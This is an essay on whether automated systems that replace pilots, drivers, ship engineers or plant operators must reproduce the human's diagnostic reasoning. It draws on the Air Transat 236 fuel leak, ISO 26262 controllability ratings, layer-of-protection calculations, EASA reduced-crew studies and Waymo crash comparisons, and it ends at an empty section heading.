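# Must an automated system that replaces a human do everything the human could reasonably have done?

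## What a human operator supplies beyond the written procedures

Designers who automate the job of a pilot, driver, ship's engineer or plant operator can copy the written procedures, but people in these jobs also do work that no procedure describes. They notice when readings do not fit together, work out what has gone wrong and act on that conclusion, sometimes before any alarm. Safety engineers and regulators have to decide how much of this reasoning an automated replacement needs to supply. The case of an airliner that ran out of fuel over the Atlantic in 2001 shows what the reasoning involves and how easily competent people can fail at it.

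### Air Transat Flight 236

On 24 August 2001 an Airbus A330 of the Canadian airline Air Transat left Toronto for Lisbon with 306 people and 46.9 metric tons of fuel on board. *All Engines-out Landing Due to Fuel Exhaustion* (2004), by Portugal's accident investigation authority, GPIAA, is the main account of the flight. A week before the flight, technicians changing the right engine had fitted together a fuel tube and a hydraulic tube of different design standards. The tubes pressed hard against each other, and at 04:38 UTC, in mid-ocean, the fuel tube cracked. The leak grew from half a ton an hour to about 13 tons an hour, while the two engines together were burning about 5 tons an hour.

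About twenty minutes later the pilots noticed that the right engine was low on oil. By 05:21 they were reporting 14.5 litres at 65 °C and 150 psi on the right, against 18.2 litres at 110 °C and 80 psi on the left. Rolls-Royce, the engine's maker, later traced these readings to the crack. Fuel cools the oil in a heat exchanger on its way to the engine. The crack was downstream of the exchanger, so much more fuel passed through the exchanger than the engine was burning. The oil grew colder and thicker, the pump pressure rose, and less oil flowed back to the reservoir, where the gauge measures quantity. The pilots found no such combination of readings in their manuals and suspected the instruments. The airline's maintenance centre could not explain the readings either.

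Meanwhile an automatic system was pumping 3.2 tons of fuel forward from a tank in the tail. The fuel went into the right wing and from there to the leak. This kept the wings closer to balance and delayed the imbalance advisory by 15 or 25 minutes (GPIAA gives both figures). The advisory appeared at 05:33. Working from memory, the pilots opened the crossfeed valve, which connects the two sides of the fuel system, and switched off the right-wing pumps. The left wing now fed both engines and the leak. Nobody had opened the printed checklist, which includes a caution to use the fuel-leak procedure instead if the crew suspects a leak.

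The pilots only then saw that the total fuel was about 7 tons below prediction. At 05:45 they turned towards Lajes in the Azores. Cabin crew looked for escaping fuel in the dark and saw none. The pilots decided that a computer fault was to blame, and believed this until after the right engine stopped at 06:13. The left engine stopped at 06:26, about 65 nautical miles from the airport. The captain glided the aircraft for 19 minutes to a hard landing. Eighteen people were injured in the evacuation, and nobody died.

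Each of the odd readings had a harmless explanation when taken alone:

| Visible from | Reading | Harmless explanation | Explanation if fuel is leaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 04:38 | Total fuel, and predicted fuel at Lisbon, falling too fast | Gauge or computer error | Fuel is leaving the aircraft unburned |
| 04:44 | Right engine's oil low, and later seen to be cold and at high pressure | Faulty oil sensors | Extra fuel flow is cooling the oil |
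| 05:11 | A 19-minute transfer from the tail tank, complete about 20 minutes early | Routine balancing | The right wing is running low |
| 05:33 | Right wing 3 tons lighter than the left | Uneven consumption | The loss is on the right |

The missing fuel can be calculated with a simple sum, because fuel on board plus fuel used should equal fuel at departure. At 05:33 there were 12.2 tons on board and the engines had burned about 28, which accounts for some 40 of the original 46.9 tons. The other 6.65 tons had gone overboard. The sum alone is not enough to distinguish a leak from a broken gauge, but a broken gauge would not have cooled the engine oil. A general computer fault would explain everything in the table, which is presumably why it appealed to the crew, but it would not explain why the problems were confined to the right-hand side.

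No alarm reported the leak because no alarm combined these readings. The A330's warning system alerted the crew when a monitored value left its normal range, but the oil values stayed within their operating limits. The computer that predicted fuel at destination accounted only for what the engines were burning. Air Transat's manual told pilots to do the sum when passing a waypoint, but the last required fuel check was at 04:58, when the total was still within 1% of plan. According to GPIAA, this design rested on the assumption that leaks were rare and that "routine fuel quantity monitoring and common sense" would lead a crew to the cause. In 2002 Airbus offered airlines an alert that does the sum automatically and warns of a shortfall above 3.5 tons. At the leak rates of Flight 236, the shortfall passed 3.5 tons at about 05:20.

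### Basic terms

The cracked tube was a *hidden fault*, a fault that no alarm or single indication reveals, so an operator has to infer it from several readings or from what is missing. Whether a fault is hidden depends on the equipment around it. If the 2002 alert had been installed, the same crack would have set off a caution.

Pilots routinely use *diagnostic reasoning*, which means working out which fault best explains what they observe, including faults that no procedure lists. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018) is a study for NASA of what it would take to replace one of an airliner's two pilots. Its examples include a steady loss of airspeed that points to ice on the wings, and a drop in fuel flow that, together with odd fan-speed readings and a loud noise, points to engine damage. Pilots can reach such conclusions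 well before an alert. The study found that the relationships they rely on are not systematically documented, and that much of what pilots know is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people use reliably but cannot fully state as rules.

A *listed procedure* is a written response tied to a stated trigger. The fuel-imbalance checklist is a clear case, since a specific advisory prompts the crew to use it. The fuel-leak checklist is a less clear case because no display would ever prompt its use. Airbus had written it after earlier incidents, and it was in the cockpit, but its trigger was the crew's conclusion that fuel was leaking. If a designer copied every page of the A330's handbook into software, the software would contain the right response to the leak but have no way to determine when to use it.

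A *human-replacement function* is an automated function that takes over a human operator's work, so that nobody relies on a human to do it at the time. The A330's fuel computer moved fuel between tanks on its own, but when it could no longer keep the right tank filled, it displayed an advisory and left the problem to the pilots. It was therefore not a human-replacement function for handling fuel leaks.

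That arrangement is an example of *credit for human action*, the risk reduction that safety analysts assume because they expect a human to notice a problem and respond. They do not always write the credit down. Autopilots disconnect when their sensors disagree too much, and the pilots are then "expected to save the day", as Alves and colleagues put it. They add that formal hazard assessments mostly do not examine whether this handover is safe. A designer who removes the pilot therefore has to find the unwritten credits too.

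### What operators did, could have done and could reasonably have done

"What the human would have done" can refer to three different sets of behaviour, and Flight 236 pulls them apart.

This crew opened the crossfeed valve and blamed a computer. In August 1997 an Air France A320 crew in a similar position listed a leak among four possible causes, balanced the tanks anyway and lost an engine before landing. Two months earlier, a Virgin A340 crew bound for Tokyo had watched a growing fuel difference between the wings for 15 minutes. They compared the fuel remaining with what should have been left after the engines' consumption, concluded that they had a leak and turned back to London.

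Operators could possibly have done much more. From soon after 04:38, the cockpit displays gave enough information to work out that fuel was being lost. A pilot who happened to do the sum at 05:10 would have found about two tons missing. A pilot with an exceptional understanding of the engine might have inferred excess fuel flow from the cold oil. Both were possible, but Rolls-Royce needed a technical review to make the oil inference, and it would be unreasonable to expect it of two pilots at night.

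What they could reasonably have done lies between these. In ordinary use, "reasonably" covers what one can expect of a competent and careful operator with the information and time available; courts define it more exactly. GPIAA in effect expected more of the crew from 05:33, when the advisory appeared. It judged that they were "highly unlikely" to have noticed the fuel loss before then. After the advisory, the pilots should have consulted the checklist and reviewed all the fuel information before acting, and the missing 6 tons and the printed caution should have led them to the leak procedure.

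An automated system required to match what pilots actually do would differ from one required to match what they could reasonably do. Alves and colleagues discuss training an automated pilot on the behaviour of human pilots. If the training records came from crews like those of Air Transat and Air France, the system would learn to open the crossfeed valve. Recorded behaviour can also exceed what anyone would require. The Air Transat captain had no training in gliding an airliner, and GPIAA called his handling of the descent remarkable. A specification based on reasonable conduct would include diagnosing the leak, which he failed to do, but might well not require the landing that saved everyone.

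A human operator often has several reasonable actions available in one situation. GPIAA calculated that the aircraft would have reached Lajes with 5,136 kg of fuel if the crew had completed the procedure for an engine leak at 05:45, and with 3,785 kg if they had used the one for a leak they could not locate. If they had left the crossfeed valve closed and not balanced the fuel, they would have landed with 3,854 kg. A replacement needs one adequate response in each situation where a reasonable operator would have had one, so it does not have to be capable of all three. "Everything the human could reasonably have done" is therefore best read as referring to every such situation rather than every reasonable action.

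What an operator could reasonably have done also depends on training. Few airlines, if any, had taught crews to recognise fuel leaks before 2001, and neither Air Transat pilot had ever experienced one, which makes their mistake easier to excuse. Air Transat then added leak scenarios to its simulator programme. The same mistake by a crew trained a few years later would look much worse, so a designer who wants a system to match a reasonable operator has to specify which operator and what training that operator has had.

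### Three senses of "must"

People who agree on the behaviour can still talk past each other about whether a replacement "must" supply it.

Some safety analyses assume that a pilot will catch a particular failure. If the pilot is replaced, something else must catch it, or the calculated risk will be wrong. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on airliner systems, lets an applicant for certification count on the crew to recognise a failure and reduce its effects, but not as a substitute for appropriate design. The applicant should also check that the crew has the time and physical means to respond, and consider what happens if they respond late or not at all.

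A false assumption can be deadly even when it breaks no rule. After the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the design's assumptions about pilots in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). When MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, activated unintentionally, the accident pilots did not respond as the hazard assessments had assumed. The NTSB noted that FAA guidance at the time allowed such assumptions without clear direction on how several simultaneous alerts might affect a crew.

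"Must" can also state what an applicant has to show before an authority grants a certificate. The US rule that the FAA guidance interprets requires that the flight crew receive information about unsafe operating conditions in time to correct them. Because the rule assumes a crew, the applicant and the authority would have to decide what replaces this warning when nobody is on board.

A legal duty is different because it binds a person or company and a breach has consequences. Airbus only recommended its fuel-discrepancy alert, so airlines were free to decline it, but France's aviation authority issued a directive that made a revised leak procedure compulsory from 23 November 2002. The law may also allow discretion. In an emergency that requires immediate action, US rules let the pilot in command depart from any flight rule "to the extent required to meet that emergency". Alves and colleagues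 observe that turning this permission into requirements for a machine would require someone to rank and list the appropriate actions for every emergency.

In practice, an aircraft can meet a requirement in one of these senses but not in another. The 737 MAX held its approval while a premise of its safety analysis was false, and the A330 flew lawfully with no leak alarm. So the law does not necessarily require a pilot's replacement to find a fault just because a safety analysis relied on the pilot to find it. But the analysis does need to be redone once the pilot has gone.

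### Four views

There are four main views on how much of the human's reasoning a replacement has to supply. On the first view, it must reproduce every function the human performed, including diagnostic reasoning. On the second, the only requirement is that total risk be no higher with the automation than with the human, whatever mix of abilities achieves this. On the third, it must act at least as well in each situation as a competent and careful human would. On the fourth, it doesn't have to do anything that redesign or tighter operating limits can make unnecessary. For example, an aircraft with a dependable leak alarm would not need a pilot, human or artificial, who can deduce a leak from cold oil.

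## The view that every human function must be reproduced

The plainest statement of this view comes from naval engineering. Michael Roa manages machinery controls engineering for uncrewed ships at the US Navy's Naval Sea Systems Command. In *Autonomous Machinery Control Systems for Naval Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2024), he writes that designers "must anticipate every conceivable function normally performed by humans" and automate it. These functions range from daily maintenance to recovery from fires, floods and major breakdowns, where the damage is recoverable.

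His reason is the length of the missions, since the Navy wants ships that can run for 30 days or more with nobody on board. Existing rules for merchant ships let a crew leave the engine room unattended for up to 24 hours and call for only modest automation, which starts a standby pump when the running one fails, slows or stops an engine that is in trouble, transfers fuel and manages the electrical load. The engine room is safe to leave partly because people elsewhere on the ship can still respond to alarms, reset machinery after a shutdown, set the valves, fight fires and pump out floodwater.

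Roa compares crewed and uncrewed ships function by function:

| Function | Crewed ship | Uncrewed ship |
|---|---|---|
| Routine maintenance | Crew do it by hand | Control system does it, or the equipment needs none during the mission |
| Checking equipment | Watch-standers walk round, looking and listening | More sensors, cameras, and sound and vibration monitoring |
| Setting up systems | Crew open valves and start machines | Control system puts every valve and machine in the right state |
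| Evening out wear | Crew switch between machines, usually once a day | Control system switches them, daily or by running hours |
| Recovering from breakdowns | Crew troubleshoot, reset safety devices and restart | Control system checks whether the problem has gone, then resets and restarts |
| Fire and flooding | Crew shut down equipment, close doors and valves, and start pumps and fire suppression | Control system does all this when it detects fire or flooding |

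He follows this with a longer list of about sixty items in eight groups. Most tie a response to a measurement. For example, if the pressure difference across a strainer shows that it is clogged, the system cleans it or switches to another. Troubleshooting has a single line, "General troubleshooting and analysis of diagnostics", at the end of the group on machinery breakdowns. An earlier item, on predicting failures from trends in temperature, pressure and flow, partly overlaps with it.

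The table has a similar gap. A crew troubleshoots a breakdown, while the uncrewed ship's control system only has to confirm that the problem is gone. It could do that by checking that the oil pressure was normal again, without any information about why it had dropped. The full list covers strainers in detail but gives very little guidance on finding a hidden fault, although that is surely a "conceivable function". Roa does not present the list as complete. He says that engineers still have to write detailed requirements and that the Navy is preparing a design manual. He also suggests a system that would constantly review data from across the ship and recommend action against damage, which is closer to diagnostic reasoning.

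### The driver in the safety analysis

Roa mostly states the requirement. A fuller argument for it comes from road vehicles, where Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, point out that the safety analysis of an ordinary car already assumes a driver who handles equipment failures. (The piece is an excerpt from their conference paper *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*.) They have in mind a company that adds a self-driving kit to a car that somebody else designed. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

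1. Engineers judged the car's equipment safe with credit for human action, because they expected a competent driver to cope with certain failures.
2. Removing the driver removes the credit.
3. So the kit has to supply each credited action, or someone has to assess the equipment again without it.

This is the "must" of safety analysis, not of certification or law.

Koopman, Kane and Black list driver actions that they have noted or sometimes experienced themselves. Drivers press hard on the brake pedal when the power assistance fails, and keep control of the car when a tyre bursts. On a slippery road, they pump the brakes manually if the anti-lock system times out after long activation. They find a path after debris has wrecked the windscreen. If the lights fail at speed, they stop the car using whatever light there is, even starlight. They also try to limit the harm when the car delivers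 power they did not request. Koopman, Kane and Black would add any defect that owners have already reported in comparable production cars, such as a drivetrain that indicates the opposite of the car's actual direction of travel.

These failures occur in the car, not in the self-driving software, so a company could test its software for a long time on cars without faults and never encounter them. The company may not know which failures matter. Without access to the original analysis, it has to guess or reconstruct what the driver was expected to do.

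Designers also rely on the driver in ways less obvious than braking. Mohan, Törngren and Behere (2017), in *A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving*, worked with the brakes of the Swedish truck maker Scania. They explain that when a driver will notice a failure quickly, designers can reasonably focus on making the fault detectable instead of preventing it. A red warning lamp that tells the driver to stop at once then partly substitutes for a more reliable component, but only if there is a driver to see it.

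People also keep machines out of conditions they were not built for. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) observe that engineers often define safety only within the conditions in which a system is approved to work, called its operating envelope, and rely on human judgement to stay within it. A pilot, for example, is supposed to avoid extreme weather. Without a pilot, something else has to decide not to fly in such weather and respond safely if conditions change without warning during a flight.

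### What losing the driver does to an ISO 26262 rating

ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of road vehicle electronics, scores how well drivers can be expected to avoid harm when equipment fails, and calls this *controllability*. Helen Monkhouse, an automotive safety engineer, writes in the University of York's *Controllability in a highly automated driving context* (2020) that automotive safety practice assumes a driver who is in control and responsible for safety.

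Engineers score each hazard on severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S0, for no injuries, to S3, for injuries that are or may be fatal. Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Controllability runs from C0, for hazards that are generally controllable, to C3, for those that are difficult or impossible to control. Together the scores determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D. The standard calls for more rigorous development and testing at higher levels.

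*Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US road-safety regulator, reproduces the standard's table. For a failure that could kill (S3) in a situation that cars are in much of the time (E4), the required level is B if drivers can control the failure easily (C1), C if they can normally control it (C2), and D if they mostly cannot (C3).

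Adding the three numbers reproduces the rest of the table. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is labeled "QM", for quality management, meaning ordinary quality control is enough. Replacing an easy C1 with a C3 adds 2 to the total. The severe, frequent hazard goes from 8 to 10, or from B to D. An equally severe hazard in a much less common situation (S3 and E2) goes from 6 to 8, so the standard requires level B for a fault that needed only ordinary quality control with a driver on board.

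Brewer and colleagues worked through these ratings for a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane. They gave an unexpected loss of the system a B rating if the driver was engaged in driving and a D if the driver had stopped paying attention. The rating stayed at D for all the higher levels of automation. A second hazard, in which the system itself steers the car out of its lane, was rated D even with an attentive driver. Only a C3 can produce a D, so the analysts had given the attentive driver no credit for correcting this fault, and the rating stayed the same when the driver stopped paying attention.

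The study also rated ordinary power steering, assuming an engaged driver. It gave a sudden loss of power assistance a B, and in that case the driver still has a mechanical connection to the wheels. In a self-driving car, however, the assistance motor may be the only thing that can turn the wheels, in which case the same fault would be a complete loss of steering. The study rated that failure D for cars that steer electronically with no mechanical connection.

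Premise 2 needs a qualification. ISO 26262 gives no clear guidance on scoring controllability in highly automated vehicles, some of which may have no steering wheel or pedals. Brewer and colleagues assumed C3, the most cautious choice. But the standard's definition of controllability also counts the reactions of passengers and people nearby, and a sufficiently independent system in the vehicle could catch some failures. So removing the driver removes the driver's contribution to controllability, though the designer can try to make up for it by other means.

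### The same loss in a process plant

Engineers at chemical plants and refineries often use *layer of protection analysis*, which estimates the frequency of an accident to the nearest power of ten. They start with how often something goes wrong and multiply by the probability that each safeguard fails. The following figures are only an illustration. Suppose that a fault that could lead to an accident occurs once in ten years, that an operator who receives an alarm fails to stop it one time in ten, and that an automatic shutdown fails one time in a hundred:

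- With the operator: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year, or one in 10,000 years.
- Without the operator: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents a year, or one in 1,000 years.

The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If they do, an automated function that failed no more than one time in ten would restore the original figure. A shutdown system ten times as reliable would also restore it, without reproducing anything the operator did.

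It is realistic to assume that an operator will fail one time in ten. In *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive classes an alarm with a human response as a low-integrity safeguard if it reduces risk by a factor of up to 10. Companies that want to claim a larger reduction have to meet the stricter standard for safety instrumented systems.

According to *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), some companies give no credit for an operator's response to an alarm, while others allow a factor of up to 100. This matters for premise 1 because the size of the loss from removing an operator depends partly on how much credit the company gives that response. At a company that gives no credit, the calculated frequency in the example is 0.001 with or without the operator, so there is no credit to replace. At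 a company that claims the full factor of 100, removing the same operator raises the calculated frequency from 0.00001 to 0.001.

The credit claimed for the operator may also be wrong. Stack and Delanoy, two Dow Chemical engineers, say in their presentation *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* that safety teams often find it difficult to tell whether they are claiming the right amount. Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, asks whether plants do enough to make sure the response has a 90% chance of success. If the operator in the example actually fails half the time, the true frequency was already 0.0005, and removing the operator only doubles it.

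*LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011), a conference paper on human error in these calculations, notes that a human can start an accident as well as protect against one. If the operator caused half of the initial faults in the example, automation that made no such mistakes would halve their frequency to 0.05 a year. The result would be 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 a year, which is still five times the original figure. With no other change, automation would match the original figure only if the operator had caused nine out of ten initial faults.

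### How much the argument proves

The argument can cover diagnostic reasoning as well as simple reactions. Most of Koopman, Kane and Black's examples are failures that a driver would notice at once, like a burst tyre, but the A330's designers relied on pilots to recognise a fuel leak.

A more serious difficulty is that the conclusion allows an alternative to reproducing the function. Koopman, Kane and Black say that the self-driving system needs an adequate ability to do what the driver did, "or an alternate safety argument must be made". Roa writes of "every conceivable function", but accepts equipment that needs no maintenance in place of a machine that can maintain it. The argument therefore shows that nobody may drop a function without reassessing safety, but not that a replacement must reproduce every function, or even every credited one. To reach the strict view, its defenders would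 have to add that reassessment will usually fail. They have some grounds for this when a company reuses existing equipment, because its designers may have accepted a lower integrity level because they could rely on a driver. The claim is much weaker for equipment designed from scratch.

Some human tasks exist only because a human is there. Many locomotives have an "alerter", which cuts the power and applies the brakes if the driver does not respond to a prompt, typically within 30 seconds. Drivers usually respond by pushing a large button. It would be absurd to build a machine to push it. Roa's own list includes sewage treatment and air conditioning for the bridge, which he wants for when people are aboard. Mohan and colleagues tell engineers to mark every diagnostic check on parts that the driver touches, such as the brake pedal, because these checks are probably redundant in a vehicle without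 a driver.

The reply is that a function is what a task achieves, not the movements it involves. A train's alerter checks that the driver is still capable of driving, and a computer driver needs a similar check. Mohan and colleagues similarly say that after marking the checks on the brake pedal, the engineer has to decide how the automated driver will send the brakes the information that used to come through the pedal. This is a good reply, but it makes the view less strict than it sounds. Someone has to decide what each task was for, and some tasks, such as running the sewage plant, have no purpose on an empty ship.

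Reproducing every human function also introduces safety risks. The Norwegian Forum for Autonomous Ships, whose guidance Roa surveys, thinks a ship that handles all situations by itself may be realistic over short distances in very controlled environments. Elsewhere it considers such a ship unlikely in the near term, because of the "very high complexity in ship systems and correspondingly high risks for malfunctions". Every added function can fail in its own way. A car without automatic lane centring, for example, cannot be steered off the road by a lane-centring fault. Leaving out a function does not remove the danger it was meant to deal with, as defenders of the view can point out, since a ship without automatic fire-fighting can still catch fire. But that danger justifies adding the function only if the function prevents more harm than it causes.

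The argument from lost credit also does not cover rescues that no analyst counted on. The company that gives its operator no credit calculates an accident frequency of 0.001 a year whether or not anyone is in the control room. If the operator stops nine faults out of ten, the real frequency has been 0.0001, and it will rise tenfold when the operator leaves, although no number in the safety analysis will change.

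Koopman and Widen describe incidents with driverless taxis that show how much ordinary driving falls outside such an analysis. In one, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but also hit the person. After stopping, the robotaxi lost track of the pedestrian and pulled over, dragging the person underneath. San Francisco's fire department has reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with emergency crews. A controllability score for the brakes or the steering would not cover looking for an injured person before moving off or getting out of a fire engine's way, because neither is a response to equipment failure. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that human drivers make all of these mistakes too.

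A defender of the strict view can take such cases as a reason to start from what people do rather than from what analysts wrote down. But while analysts can finish a list of credited actions, it is far from clear that they could ever finish a list of everything useful that people do, even with the long lists of prompts in UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles.

Opponents can also say that the operator's rescues were a bonus, since the safety analysis did not count them. If the authorities accepted the plant at 0.001 accidents a year without the operator's help, the owner is free to give that help up. This is a correct reading of the safety analysis, but the plant's neighbours would still face ten times their previous risk, and they might not be reassured that the authorities had approved the higher level.

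## The view that only overall safety must be equal

Under the equal-safety standard, an automated system only has to keep total risk no higher than it was with the human. Supporters point out that human operators cause accidents as well as prevent them, so a machine that lacks a valuable human skill can still be safer overall if it avoids enough of the accidents that operators cause.

Flight 236 supports this view more than it first appears to. The aircraft would have reached Lajes with fuel to spare if the pilots had ignored the fuel imbalance and left the crossfeed valve shut. A computer that had not detected the leak, but had a rule to divert when total fuel ran low, might have achieved the same result.

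### The net-risk calculation

Some invented figures show how the comparison works. Suppose that over a million hours of operation, equipment faults would cause 5 accidents if nobody intervened. Human operators prevent 3 of these but cause 4 accidents of their own. The automation prevents none and causes 0.5. The last column shows the result if the humans are slightly better at catching faults.

| Accidents per million hours | Humans who prevent 3 | Automation | Humans who prevent 4 |
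|---|---|---|---|
| From equipment faults, if nobody intervenes | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Prevented by the operator | −3 | 0 | −4 |
| Caused by the operator | +4 | +0.5 | +4 |
| Total | 6 | 5.5 | 5 |

Even without any diagnostic ability, the automation is safer than the first group of humans, but it is more dangerous than the second.

The 5 equipment faults appear in every column, so they don't affect the comparison. The automation is safer only if it removes more human-caused accidents than it gives up in human rescues. Here it removes 3.5, so the humans must prevent fewer than 3.5 for it to be safer. The result therefore depends on the number of rescues, which is the hardest number to find because investigators study accidents, while a rescue may leave no record.

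Diagnostic ability still has value under this standard. If the automation could stop just one of the five faults, its total would fall to 4.5, lower than either group's. But the standard sets no minimum for that ability, and more reliable parts would satisfy it equally well.

### What shipping and aviation authorities ask for

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) attribute an influential version of the standard to a German government ethics commission. In 2017 the commission wrote that authorities could not justify licensing automated driving unless it promised less harm than human driving, which it called "a positive balance of risks". The German car industry has used the phrase ever since.

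Shipping now has a similar worldwide standard. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), through which governments agree shipping rules, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships, called the MASS Code. The code is voluntary and took effect on 1 July 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), governments expect to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would come into force in 2032.

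IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* aims for "levels of safety and security expected of a conventional ship". The phrase contains no number, and "expected" could refer either to the accident rate that conventional ships really have or to the safety they would have if everyone followed the rules. On either reading, the benchmark includes the crew's contribution, because IMO's older rules assume a minimum crew on board, as the preamble notes.

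The code is stricter than a requirement on total safety alone. It sets separate goals for navigation, fire protection, machinery and other functions, requires human oversight, and has rules for what a ship does when it can no longer stay within its limits. An owner could hardly use a good collision record to excuse poor fire protection. The code also has a chapter on search and rescue. A crew that picks up survivors from another vessel lowers the risk to others, which a comparison of ships' own accident rates would not include.

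The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has applied the standard to extended minimum-crew operations, a proposal from aircraft manufacturers to have one pilot fly a large airliner alone during cruise while the other sleeps. EASA requires "an equivalent or higher level of safety" for these operations. This is only a partial replacement because one human stays at the controls, but equipment or new procedures would have to take over the second pilot's work of checking the first.

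EASA commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace centres to study the proposal. Their report, *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), compared it with today's two-pilot flying in about 25 scenarios. The report drew on published research, interviews, a large survey of pilots and two sets of simulator experiments, in which one pilot left the cockpit for 150 minutes.

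In one scenario, a lone pilot could find a fuel leak from an alert, from a fuel imbalance or by watching the fuel quantity over time, but nobody would be there to question the pilot's conclusion. Rutten and colleagues wrote that equal safety would require a system or procedure to do this cross-checking. They considered faults hardest to detect when there is no alert and the false reading looks normal, as when someone feeds an aircraft false satellite positions. Finding these faults depends on the pilot's training, experience and alertness.

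In one experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the single-pilot stretch, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. A sleeping colleague is not much help at first, because grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. In another experiment, a lone pilot made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport during a medical emergency, and it went uncorrected until the second pilot returned. However, crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as in normal flying, although the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

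Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a weaker finding than that the proposal is more dangerous. They had not received details of the planned systems from the manufacturers, and they did not add up accidents prevented and accidents caused. They went through what the second pilot does and looked for a substitute for each item, much as someone would who wanted every human function reproduced.

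A supporter of the equal-safety standard could object that this method counts losses and ignores gains. Pilots who sleep during cruise might be fresher for the landing, and the study could not show whether this is so. The objection is fair, but it doesn't help the manufacturers much, because an authority that requires proof of equal safety will count any uncertainty against the new system. If it knew only that the humans in the invented example prevent between 3 and 4 accidents, it would have to refuse the automation, even though the automation might well be safer.

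After the study, EASA paused its research on single-pilot airliners, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025). It had already put off its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030, as Goytia (2025) reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. Before it reconsiders, it wants cockpits that can manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and recognise security threats, among other things, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*.

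### Robotaxi crash rates

Cars provide the best evidence for the equal-safety view. The largest body of data comes from the robotaxi company Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same places:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
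|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | −85% to −99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −79% to −85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | −77% to −85% |

The intervals are based on the number of Waymo crashes in each row (about 3, 183 and 80) and leave out any uncertainty in the human rate, so they cover only chance variation in Waymo's crash counts.

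The human baseline comes from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo adjusts the human injury-crash rate upward on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. That figure is a national estimate and may be wrong for these cities. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

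Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an outside US research body, found much the same. It compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same locations, counting only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. Because there were so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

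Companies other than Waymo do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) therefore compares the mix of crashes. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, between 0.19 and 0.56 times as large depending on the definitions used. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars ran into another vehicle 0.12 times as often as another vehicle ran into them (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23). For human drivers, the ratio is 1. These figures cover all US operators that report crashes, but most of the driverless crashes were Waymo's. They cannot show whether any other company's cars crash less often than people do.

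In January 2026 the transport writer David Zipper published an essay called *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. That claim is now hard to maintain for injuries involving Waymo's cars in the cities it serves. Deaths are so rare that Waymo has not yet driven enough miles for a firm comparison.

The comparisons provide very little information about equipment faults, however. Waymo sorts its crashes by configuration, such as intersection, front-to-rear or single-vehicle, and Jang does the same. A crash involving failed brakes could fall into any of these categories. The totals, like the bottom row of the invented table, include any crashes that faults caused, but they do not show how many faults occurred or what the cars did about them.

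Single-vehicle crashes offer some evidence, because a car that loses its steering will often hit something fixed. Waymo counts 2 single-vehicle crashes with injuries, where human drivers would have had about 72, so faults can have caused at most two of these crashes. But this doesn't show that the software can infer a hidden fault, because a company fleet may have few dangerous faults, or staff may find them at the depot.

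The result also doesn't carry over to cockpits. The human benchmark for robotaxis includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers, who cause many crashes that a computer can avoid. Airline pilots are selected and trained, and they work in pairs. Automating the cockpit would therefore prevent fewer human-caused accidents, so losing the rescues that human pilots make would matter more.

### Objections to a single total

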